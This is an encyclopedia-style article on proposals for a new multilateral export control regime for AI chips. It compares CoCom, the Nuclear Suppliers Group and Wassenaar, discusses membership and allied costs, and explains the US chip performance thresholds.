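# Proposals for a new multilateral export control regime for AI chips

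## The existing export control regimes and the case for another

Since 2022, several researchers and former US officials have proposed a new group of countries to coordinate export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. AI chips are high-end data-center processors designed to train or run AI models. The group would work alongside four older regimes that cover weapons and related goods. Russia belongs to three of those regimes but would not be a member of the new group.

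Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, had argued for controls outside the established regimes since 2020, in work published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In May 2022, he and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the case for a new regime covering sensitive technology in general, not just chips. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) applied the idea to semiconductors. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* and *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* deal most directly with the failings of the old regimes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, is less closely related. It prescribes no specific policies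 but offers arguments and mechanisms for governing compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, that such a regime could draw on.

### How a regime works

The members of an export control regime negotiate a control list, a set of technical descriptions precise enough for an exporter to tell whether a product is covered. Each government then writes the list into its own law, so that a company needs a license to ship a listed item abroad. The company applies to its own government, which makes the decision; the regime itself issues no licenses and inspects no cargo. Afterwards the governments tell one another what they have refused, and sometimes what they have approved, so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot try another without its government knowing about the refusal.

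Many of the listed goods are dual-use items, with both civilian and military uses, and their entries are very detailed. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a machine tool and the measuring equipment must be kept at the same temperature for twelve hours before the tool's accuracy is tested. Lists still miss some goods, so under the guidelines governments should also require a license for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear explosive. This is an end-use control, meaning that it applies because of a good's intended use, whatever the good is.

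The existing regimes don't have the force of a treaty. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, the congressional analyst Casey (2023) notes that every such arrangement has rested on informal commitments. Governments join anyway because when one supplier country restricts a sale, the buyer tends to go to another, so the control fails and the first country's firms lose the sale. William Reinsch of CSIS quotes a former Commerce Department official who likened unilateral controls to damming half the river.

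### CoCom, the NSG and Wassenaar

Most of the precedents come from three regimes: the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulates the NSG's own account of its history, most recently as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contains its founding text. CoCom never published its lists, and outsiders know about its workings largely through historians, on whom Casey relies.

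| | CoCom (1950–1994) | NSG (from 1975) | Wassenaar (from 1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | Deny militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | Stop peaceful nuclear trade from feeding weapons programs | Prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods |
| Members | 17 at most | 48 | 33 at the founding, 42 by 2023 |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
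| Say over another member's exports | A veto, for the most tightly controlled goods | A duty to consult the member that refused a dual-use export before approving a similar one | None |
| Information exchange | Continuous and secret | Notices of refusals, yearly information meetings | Twice-yearly reports, and prompt notices of refusals for sensitive items |

CoCom began as a British and French initiative. Officials in both countries, alarmed by Soviet progress toward an atomic weapon, negotiated a list of goods with their neighbors, and by January 1950 nine governments, including the United States, had agreed on what to withhold. They kept the committee secret until 1953. According to Casey, the secrecy helped because several European governments would have struggled to defend such an arrangement at home, and because it let them deny involvement if Moscow threatened to retaliate.

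CoCom was distinctive because it reviewed individual exports. A member that wanted to sell certain advanced goods to a proscribed country had to ask the committee for an exception, and every other member had to agree. Its partners noticed that the United States both requested and vetoed more exceptions than any other member.

The United States and its European allies disagreed about how much trade to restrict. American officials often wanted something close to a total embargo, and the US could bear the loss of trade. Its exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year to less than $10 million between 1947 and 1952. The Europeans had more trade to lose. They accepted a broad embargo for a few years because of the Korean War, but by the mid-1950s the lists were shrinking again, and for most of the next four decades CoCom restricted only goods with a clear military purpose.

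It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of export controls that the United States had a lead of two to five years in electronics, which the official credited partly to the controls. The CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators traced the technology to milling machinery that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The veto applied only to exports that governments brought to the committee, so it could not stop sales that governments missed.

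The NSG grew out of a different concern. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be misused. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, then went dormant until 1991, which partly explains why secondary accounts disagree about its founding date. Casey gives 1974, and BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers US dual-use controls, gives 1992. The group revived after evidence emerged that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had pursued a secret weapons program with dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover.

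In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) added a dual-use list and the rule that proponents of a chip regime most often want to copy. When one member refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the rest, and no other member is supposed to approve such a transfer without consulting it first. People call this a "no-undercut" rule, but a member that has consulted can still go ahead, because the group takes no collective decisions on licenses. The group also has little organization to stop it. According to the IAEA circular, the NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget; Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers and the United States runs the information system. International inspections also support the controls on nuclear exports, but no such inspections exist for chips.

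Wassenaar is looser again. CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, since an East-West embargo no longer made sense to them, and they wanted Russia in whatever came next. Russia joined the negotiations in 1995 and was among the 33 founding members in July 1996. The founding text leaves the decision to allow or refuse an export as "the sole responsibility of each Participating State." If one member refuses to license a sensitive item, it must tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Another member may then approve an essentially identical sale. Its only duty is to report the approval, on the same timetable, if the refusal came within the previous three years. (Casey describes this as a duty to consult beforehand, but the text requires only notice afterwards.)

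Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement undertake to control everything on its lists, which in practice means requiring a license, but they remain free to grant that license. *Hard Then, Harder Now* therefore goes slightly too far in treating the arrangement as essentially a forum for exchanging information. The undertaking is qualified, however. A footnote in the founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the list as a "reference list," and France shared that reservation until 2009.

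The other two regimes are the Australia Group (1985), which covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR (1987). Neither lets its members veto one another's exports.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department announced controls on exports to China of certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and items destined for supercomputers or certain chip production. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige of CSIS describe the aim as halting, or at least delaying, the growth of an advanced Chinese chip industry.

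The United States could not do this alone, since it shares the equipment market with Japan and the Netherlands. It had already met this problem in 2019, when BIS restricted American sales to Huawei and the Chinese telecommunications company commissioned its chips from foreign factories that used American machines. BIS responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Nearly every maker of advanced chips uses such technology, so the rule reached manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without their governments having to act. In an interview that Casey quotes, Wolf said that some allies resent this reach into their companies' affairs, while others are quietly glad of it because they lack the legal authority or political will to impose such controls themselves.

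But the rule works only while the American technology stays in the product, and it gives foreign firms a reason to remove that technology. The CSIS paper quotes the head of ASML, the Dutch lithography company, listing Japanese and European alternatives to several kinds of American tool. It also describes a Chinese chip project in the 1990s, when Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold China sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing American companies' license applications. After the October rules, Applied Materials, a US toolmaker, cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million.

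The United States therefore went to the other suppliers directly. In January 2023 it acknowledged a deal with Japan and the Netherlands, and by March both had announced new equipment controls, though neither admitted to coordinating with the Americans. Reinsch considers this a significant victory, but notes that the circumstances were favorable because there were few producers and all were allies. If the controls spread to other technologies, there may be more producers to persuade, and they may be less friendly.

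### Why not use the regimes that exist?

Russia is the most immediate obstacle. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to the control list. Reinsch thinks Russia's membership has made agreement in Wassenaar on anything virtually impossible, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists and used the information exchange to gather intelligence. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and Wolf and Weinstein observe that a change in membership would need Russia's consent. Reinsch expects that other members would object too, leaving "Wassenaar minus three or four." Even if every member cooperated, changes would be slow because Wassenaar holds only one decision-making meeting a year.

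Blocked updates to a regime's control list matter because, until 2022, the laws of many US allies let them control little that the regimes had not listed. The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine loosened that constraint. The United States exempted countries from some of its new licensing requirements if they adopted substantially similar controls, and 37 countries committed to do so. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that allies could change their laws when they wanted to, and urged them to make the practice permanent through an institution before it faded.

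The consensus rule is only partly to blame, though. CoCom had the same rule, but it also had a small membership with a common adversary.

Wassenaar's mandate would still be a problem if Russia left. It concerns accumulations of weapons, so it does not clearly cover an AI chip bound for a commercial data center in China. Members also declared at the founding that the arrangement would "not be directed against any state or group of states" and would not impede genuine civil trade. Wolf and Weinstein want controls that respond to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, its use of commercial technology for military ends, fragile supply chains, and the use of commercial products to abuse human rights.

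This wording did not prevent members from singling out countries when they agreed about them. The same text provides for cooperation to keep sensitive goods from military users when a state's behavior causes serious concern, and in 1996 a senior State Department official said that every member had a national policy against such transfers to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The members have no such agreement on China, and a new charter would not create one among the present 42.

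Critics also complain, correctly, that nothing compels members to comply. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported as early as 2002 that the regimes were voluntary and could not enforce their members' commitments. It cited Russia's export of nuclear fuel to India, in clear violation of Russia's commitments. The United States had also failed to report 27 license denials to the Australia Group. The lack of enforcement is a weak argument for a new regime, however, because CoCom had no binding agreement or formal enforcement mechanism either. A successor built on the same informal lines would have the same defect unless its founders added a way to enforce commitments.

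Few of the proposals' supporters want to abolish the existing regimes. Wolf and Weinstein say the regimes should continue because their members' controls on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology rest on them, and that allies should keep trying to make them work. Governments outside the regimes also use the control lists to meet their obligations under UN Security Council resolutions. Reinsch, who prefers new and smaller groups, acknowledges that Wassenaar has a secretariat and a working control list that a new group would have to create from scratch. The other CSIS authors go further than most when they write that new measures are expected to replace Wassenaar.

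A harder objection is that a new regime may be no better, even if the old ones are inadequate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom had advantages that regimes modeled on it will lack. The Soviet Union frightened America's allies more than China does now, and it traded far less with the rest of the world. It also obtained a good deal of the banned technology, but its economy could not make much use of it. Chinese firms, by contrast, have been absorbing banned technology and building on it.

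## Which countries would join, and on what terms

Any government can join an export control regime, but only those whose companies make the controlled goods can keep a buyer from getting them. Few governments are in that position for AI chips. The market shares below are from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and describe the industry as of July 2026.

| Step | Who supplies it | Main supplier countries |
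|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of leading-edge logic chips | 92% in Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, essentially 100% | South Korea, United States |
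| AI chips as sold | Nvidia, about 86% | United States |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | Five firms, 70% | United States, Japan, Netherlands |

The 92 percent for Taiwan rests on research published in 2021, so it is the least current number in the table.

Akimitsu scores these markets on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 firms of equal size, and advanced packaging scores 8,100. The number of firms overstates how many governments would have to agree, since SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean.

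*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts AI chips with nuclear trade, where each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A weapons program that one of them turns away has at least five others to try. Some steps in making AI chips, however, have a single company. The comparison isn't exact, because it sets whole goods against the production steps with the fewest suppliers. But a chipmaker needs every step, so the only supplier of one step could block production. New suppliers are also slow to appear, because technology such as EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

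The main argument for a small group is that five governments (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) have jurisdiction over most of the items in the table and can agree faster than Wassenaar's 42 members. Reinsch's CSIS essay describes "mini-regimes" based on this principle, one for each technology sector, with only the countries that produce the controlled items as members.

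Each member also has a lot of bargaining power because it is hard to replace. If the Dutch government declines to control a lithography machine, the other four members have no substitute for it. A regime limited to producer countries also works better for chipmaking machines than for chips. Few customers can use an EUV tool, but a finished AI chip can pass through any country with a freight forwarder or a data center, including many that make no chips.

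### Democracies or producers

The proposals use two criteria for membership, a country's political system and what it makes. Those based on political system came first. In August 2020, CNAS published a series of essays on export controls, which Export Compliance Daily (2020) summarized as a call for more multilateral support and perhaps a new strategy toward China. In his essay, Wolf argued for plurilateral controls, which a limited group of countries coordinates outside the established regimes. In October 2021, Martijn Rasser, also writing for CNAS, argued for an alliance of "techno-democracies" whose work would include export controls.

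*COCOM's daughter?*, a 2022 article by Wolf and Weinstein in the export controls and sanctions journal WorldECR, proposes a regime founded by a core group of techno-democracies. Before taking part, each member would need to give its export control agency legal authority to control goods that no existing regime lists and to target particular countries, including China and Russia. Each would also need a much better funded control system. Wolf and Weinstein write that even the American system is short of resources, though the United States has far more licensing, technical, intelligence and enforcement staff per capita than its allies. Members would also commit to harmonize their licensing policies and coordinate enforcement.

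In return, members would work to remove most export controls on commercial and defense trade with one another, as long as the goods stayed in member countries. Most US extraterritorial controls, which cover sales by foreign companies, would also stop applying to exports from members' territory. The United States had just used the same exemption to bring allies into the controls on Russia.

The exemption has limited value because it does not recover lost sales. A Japanese toolmaker that is exempt from an American rule only because Japan has adopted the same rule still loses the Chinese sale. Its government gains control over its own exporters, and the company deals with one regulator instead of two, which may matter a good deal to officials who resent American reach. Freer trade among members could replace some of the lost revenue, though Wolf and Weinstein do not estimate how much.

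They also do not name the founding members, and list the question among those that need further study. "Techno-democracy" combines two criteria that do not always apply to the same countries. Many democracies have almost no chip industry, and a country can be important to the supply chain without being a democracy.

The CSIS article by Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige focuses instead on chip production. It proposes including Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have significant chip design, packaging and manufacturing but are outside Wassenaar. Members would share information on export controls and give one another advance notice of exports. The article calls for a coalition "broader than Wassenaar," which is hard to reconcile with the case for a small group. Taken literally, that would keep Russia in, and the article does not say which current Wassenaar members should be left out.

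Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most AI chips, but most governments do not recognize it as a state, and China would object to any body that treated it as one. Taiwan could join an informal arrangement more easily than a treaty, because governments can align their rules without settling its status. However, it might end up applying the controls without a full say in writing them.

### Adding investment and industrial policy

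Two further CSIS designs go beyond export controls. Benson and Mouradian's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* weighs five options and finds that, because of their drawbacks, none is clearly the best. It still favors a new "Economic and Technology Security Regime" that would combine export controls with investment screening and other trade tools. Members would also cooperate on supply chain problems and industrial strategy.

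*Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, by Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich, proposes a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies that would cover semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies, biotechnology, communications and uncrewed vehicles. It would have three pillars, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarizes in *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*. Under the governance pillar, members would decide how to coordinate action. Under the capacity pillar, they could coordinate their state-led investments to avoid paying twice for the same factories. The controls pillar would consist of Reinsch's mini-regimes, each made up of the countries with a significant role in one sector.

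Unlike the others, this last design does not require anyone to decide which countries are techno-democracies in general, because a country can belong to the semiconductor group without belonging to the biotechnology group. Its weakness is that it creates many bodies. Each needs a list, meetings and specialists, and according to Wolf and Weinstein, the allies are already short of specialists.

One good reason for the wider mandates is that export controls alone do not stop a company that cannot buy a machine from buying a firm that makes it. Another is that coordinated subsidies would give members something to offer an ally that loses sales. But investment screening and industrial policy involve other ministries and other laws, so agreement can fail in more places. Wolf and Weinstein expect that trying to pursue every new objective at once would probably fail, because the issues are complicated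 and countries take different sides on each. They propose that the allies first write down what they have already agreed to do about Russia, and only then draft a charter.

*Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a CNAS working group report, falls between these positions. It recommends a core of techno-democracies that would coordinate export controls and investment restrictions and could aim controls at particular countries. Because allies disagree about whether to create a new regime, it also recommends interim steps, such as using Wassenaar's group of technical experts to coordinate plurilateral controls.

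### Leaving China out

China and Russia both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The chip proposals would exclude both countries, so the new regime's membership would resemble CoCom's, even where the proposals borrow procedures from the NSG.

A chip regime would have different members from the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it would have a different purpose. The group's members disagree about a great deal, but they share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and rivals can belong because the controls are mostly aimed at other countries. A regime meant to hold back China's chip industry could hardly include China. Under a consensus rule, China could block the controls, and the other members would be telling it which buyers they suspected and which goods they planned to restrict next.

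Excluding China would solve that problem, but China would then have no obligations to the group. It could sell its own chips to any country the members had refused, without having to consult them. It could also retaliate by restricting exports of minerals whose supply it dominates. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and refines most of the world's supply of several other minerals. It began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and, as Akimitsu recounts, cut off American buyers the following year. Gallium then became much more expensive outside China.

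Akimitsu shows why a higher gallium price is less of a worry than a loss of supply. A 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by roughly 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of total cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is negligible, so even a very large price increase would barely change what the chip costs to make. But a chipmaker that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. Gallium is not geologically rare. Refiners recover it as a byproduct of aluminum production, and other countries could build the capacity to do so. That would take years and public money, which is perhaps the best argument for including industrial policy in the regime's mandate.

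In the longer term, Sastry and colleagues point out, denying China chips also strengthens its reasons to build a supply chain free of American involvement. That would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the rest of the world would be less able to govern AI through compute. An agreement that included China could instead use chips to check that both sides were keeping their promises. It would be closer to arms control than to an embargo, unlike the regimes that Wolf, Weinstein and CSIS researchers propose, and it would need a common aim that the two sides do not have now.

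The choice of members depends on the regime's purpose. A regime meant to stay ahead of China has to exclude it. If the aim is to keep dangerous AI capabilities from third countries or armed groups, excluding China, a major chip producer, would make as little sense as running the Nuclear Suppliers Group without Russia, and even less as Chinese chips improved.

### What allies would give up

The United States appeals to its allies on the basis of shared security, but the commercial losses from export controls fall unevenly. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset those losses if it wants cooperation to last. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, some policymakers and executives in Tokyo feared that the restrictions would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms that depend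 heavily on Chinese customers.

Allies also have a commercial reason to stay out. In *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Emily Kilcrease of CNAS warned that if other countries did not adopt similar controls, their firms would have a strong incentive to "backfill," or sell China what American firms no longer could. An ally that joins therefore gives up both its existing sales of controlled goods to China and the chance to win the American firms' former customers. Kilcrease urged Washington to focus on the main producer countries and on the technologies where backfilling was most likely.

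As supporters of a regime point out, common rules remove this temptation for everyone at once, and Wolf and Weinstein give this as one reason industry should support the effort. But the same rules still cost a country more if its companies sell more to China. The CSIS article says American officials should persuade allied governments to put long-term security above short-term economic interests. Park's proposal seems more likely to last, since a government that has to defend lost jobs needs to show that it got something in return. Only the two designs that include industrial policy contain an obvious way to compensate countries for such losses.

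Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that American plans depend on the country. But in early November 2026, Reuters reported that a possible $45 billion investment by SK Hynix in New York was meeting resistance. Such investment is one of the few large benefits Washington could use to offset lost sales in China.

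Allies also disagree about China. CEPA's *Export Controls* describes the United States as willing to sacrifice trade for security. It says the European Union has hardened its view of China, but that Germany and other important members doubt that close alignment with Washington is worthwhile. CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* accepts that a campaign to decouple from China has limited appeal in Europe and parts of Asia. It recommends basing the case for controls on China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries instead. European governments have their own complaints about all three, so this argument is probably more persuasive. But it would give the regime a vaguer mandate, because a complaint about trade practices does not specify which chips to restrict.

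CoCom gives only limited reason for optimism, because its members quarreled even though they feared their adversary more than today's allies fear China and traded less with it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how Washington, frustrated with weak enforcement, imposed extraterritorial controls on its own allies, which caused political crises in the alliances. China-US Focus concludes that a new American-led regime would probably have narrower support than CoCom and looser restrictions. That is a fair forecast for a regime as broad as CoCom, which covered much of East-West trade. A regime limited to a few machines and chips would require less of its members, and the 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands shows that allies will sometimes agree to controls that narrow.

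### Chinese chips as an outside supply

A group of suppliers loses its leverage once buyers can go elsewhere, most likely to China. China currently looks like a modest alternative. Akimitsu puts Nvidia's market share at 86 percent, which leaves about 14 percent for all other makers of AI chips, including Chinese firms. In her 2023 War on the Rocks article, Kilcrease judged that China could not replace the restricted technology on its own in the short term, because American firms dominated both the tools for making advanced chips and the design of AI processors.

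Market shares measure past sales, so they don't show what Chinese factories could export to a buyer that the members had refused. They suggest that a regime could have an effect now, but they are poor evidence about 2030. Kilcrease warned in the same article that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time.

Wessner (2026), who co-wrote the earlier CSIS proposal, similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so the United States should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation. If controls can achieve only delay, a regime that takes a decade to negotiate may lose much of its value before it takes effect.

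### How far governments have gone

The closest thing to a working regime of this kind is still the early 2023 arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls it a political success and a milestone because the three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the existing multilateral regimes, to address a China-specific problem. She credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built through cooperation on Russia, but she regards the arrangement as a single tactical victory. Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control. For example, they did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

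On September 6, 2024, BIS introduced a framework for plurilateral controls. By then, individual Wassenaar members were adopting their own controls on critical technologies outside the arrangement. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats this as an early step toward a new regime that still needs strategic agreement among the countries involved. Parallel national rules do not oblige countries to keep their rules aligned or to consult one another before changing them, even though such rules can look much like a regime.

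Later American moves have done little to bring in partners. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified how its licensing rules apply to advanced computing exports bound for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which tightened American controls but added no partner. In July, *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) was still urging Washington to rally its partners on chipmaking equipment. Trade agreements are another possible route, but Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS cautions that a partner's binding promise to align with American economic security measures does not guarantee that its policy will change.

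Allies also have to judge whether the United States will maintain its own controls. Park notes that reported disagreements within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, have raised doubts about American commitment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over controls and enforcing them robustly, with a middle path more likely than either. If the United States bargains, allies such as Japan and the Netherlands could accept years of lost sales to support a common control that the United States later trades away.

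## What would be controlled, and how the list would change

Besides listing products, a government can control exports based on their intended use or their buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, has an end-use rule for unlisted goods. The best-known end-user control is the US Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions, including Huawei, that firms need a license to supply.

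Wolf and Weinstein want a new regime to combine lists of controlled goods with controls on how goods are used and who buys them, because many goods that help an army are also widely sold for harmless uses. Listing ordinary servers would make a foreign hospital wait for a license to buy one, but leaving them uncontrolled would let a weapons laboratory buy them freely. Their first suggested joint control therefore covers unlisted goods bound for military users in countries under an arms embargo. The United States and several allies already have similar rules, so most of the work would be aligning them.

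Buyers can evade controls that target them by hiding their identity. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study (Allen and Goldston, 2025), describes how the Commerce Department stopped Intel in 2015 from selling processors to four Chinese organizations whose supercomputer served nuclear weapons research. The department then generally refused to allow sales of advanced chips to customers working with the Chinese military, but shell companies bought the chips instead. In October 2022, it responded by restricting AI chip sales to all of China. For the chips themselves, a list has therefore worked better than judging each customer, although it needs a definition of an AI chip that engineers cannot easily design around.

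### The American threshold, worked through

The US definition depends mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in which the bureau (BIS) reprinted the whole entry for AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The score adds up all the processing units on the chip.

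Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 990 × 16, or 15,840, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the 8-bit speed.

The entry has two tiers, and exports to China need a license in both. The second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It covers small, slower chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

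| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if they score below 4,800. BIS last amended its chip rules in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to these numbers.

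An engineer could use the table to design a data-center chip that can be sold to China without a license. A chip scoring 4,799 avoids the first row, but to avoid the others it would need an area of about 3,000 square millimeters, several times that of the largest single chips. At a score of 2,399, the required area falls to about 750 square millimeters, which is feasible, but the chip would be 85 percent slower than the H100.

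The first version of the rule was much easier to get around. It applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia's H800 had the speed but slower links. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until BIS revised the rule in October 2023. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original four criteria with the two tiers.

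Even a well-chosen threshold only determines who has to apply for a license. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse every application to send listed chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports from the United States if a chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips.

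A chip can exceed three times the US threshold and still be exported to China with the US government's permission. Members of a regime could adopt identical lists but differ completely in which exports they allow. Japan's 2023 equipment controls, for example, did not include a presumption of denial.

### Changing the list without Russia

To add a technology such as quantum computers to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, a member drafts an entry, the members' technical experts discuss its wording and parameters, and the proposal goes to the yearly plenary, where a single objection can stop it. CSIS estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years, and Allen and Goldston say it can take that long even in favorable circumstances. By comparison, one year passed between Nvidia's first restricted chip and BIS's correction of the H800 problem.

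Under "Wassenaar minus one", the willing members get around the objection by each adopting nationally a control that Russia has blocked or would block. Several governments did something similar in 2024. France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July, all covering the same two fields, and Spain tightened its dual-use rules in August. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan announced new controls on three consecutive days in September, almost certainly in coordination. Norway joined in October.

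The American rule also gives other countries an incentive to adopt equivalent controls, because exporters can ship certain technologies to those that do without an individual license. According to CSIS, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

This route is particularly difficult for the European Union because its members control exports separately but share a market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's trade chief, pointed out that a company can move goods freely from a member state that controls them to one that may not control them, then export them from there. A Commission white paper proposed a legal framework that would let member states adopt controls discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. In May 2024 EU ministers called for "further analysis" of an act that would temporarily add new items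 to the EU list. VDMA, the engineering industry association, wanted governments to go ahead regardless of Russian vetoes, while two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate European regime.

Some experts cited by CSIS largely think a new institution is unnecessary. They see licensing exceptions for countries with equivalent controls as the future of export controls, and describe the result as a de facto multilateral regime. It needs no charter and no agreed statement about China, which European governments would be reluctant to sign. It can also change as quickly as national governments can write rules.

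That case is strong for writing lists, but the eleven countries do not include South Korea or Taiwan, two of the five main suppliers. The US government alone decides whose controls count as equivalent, and CSIS expects it may return to extraterritorial measures if partners do not keep up. The exception also does not require governments to tell one another which sales they have refused. A small permanent body that circulated draft entries and notices of refusals would fill these gaps with much less effort than the broad regimes some of the proposals describe.

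### What allied law allows

Three years after Wolf and Weinstein complained of gaps in allied law, Allen and Goldston used official statements and documents to examine that law in the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They included the United States and China for comparison, and sorted each government's powers into four types.

| Control based on | United States | Allies studied | China |
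|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can apply to China as a whole and to foreign-made goods | Can go beyond the regimes' lists; no China-wide controls, with Taiwan a partial exception | Can apply to single countries and to foreign-made goods |
| Named buyers | Entity List | None in the EU, apart from sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | A list similar to the US one |
| End use | Includes advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with an untested EU power over cyber-surveillance | Any use likely to endanger national security or interests |
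| Services by citizens and firms | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Any use that could endanger national security or interests |

Allies can generally control some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment now, without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. The Dutch government based its 2023 equipment controls on an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states impose their own controls for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 law to require export licenses for 23 types of equipment.

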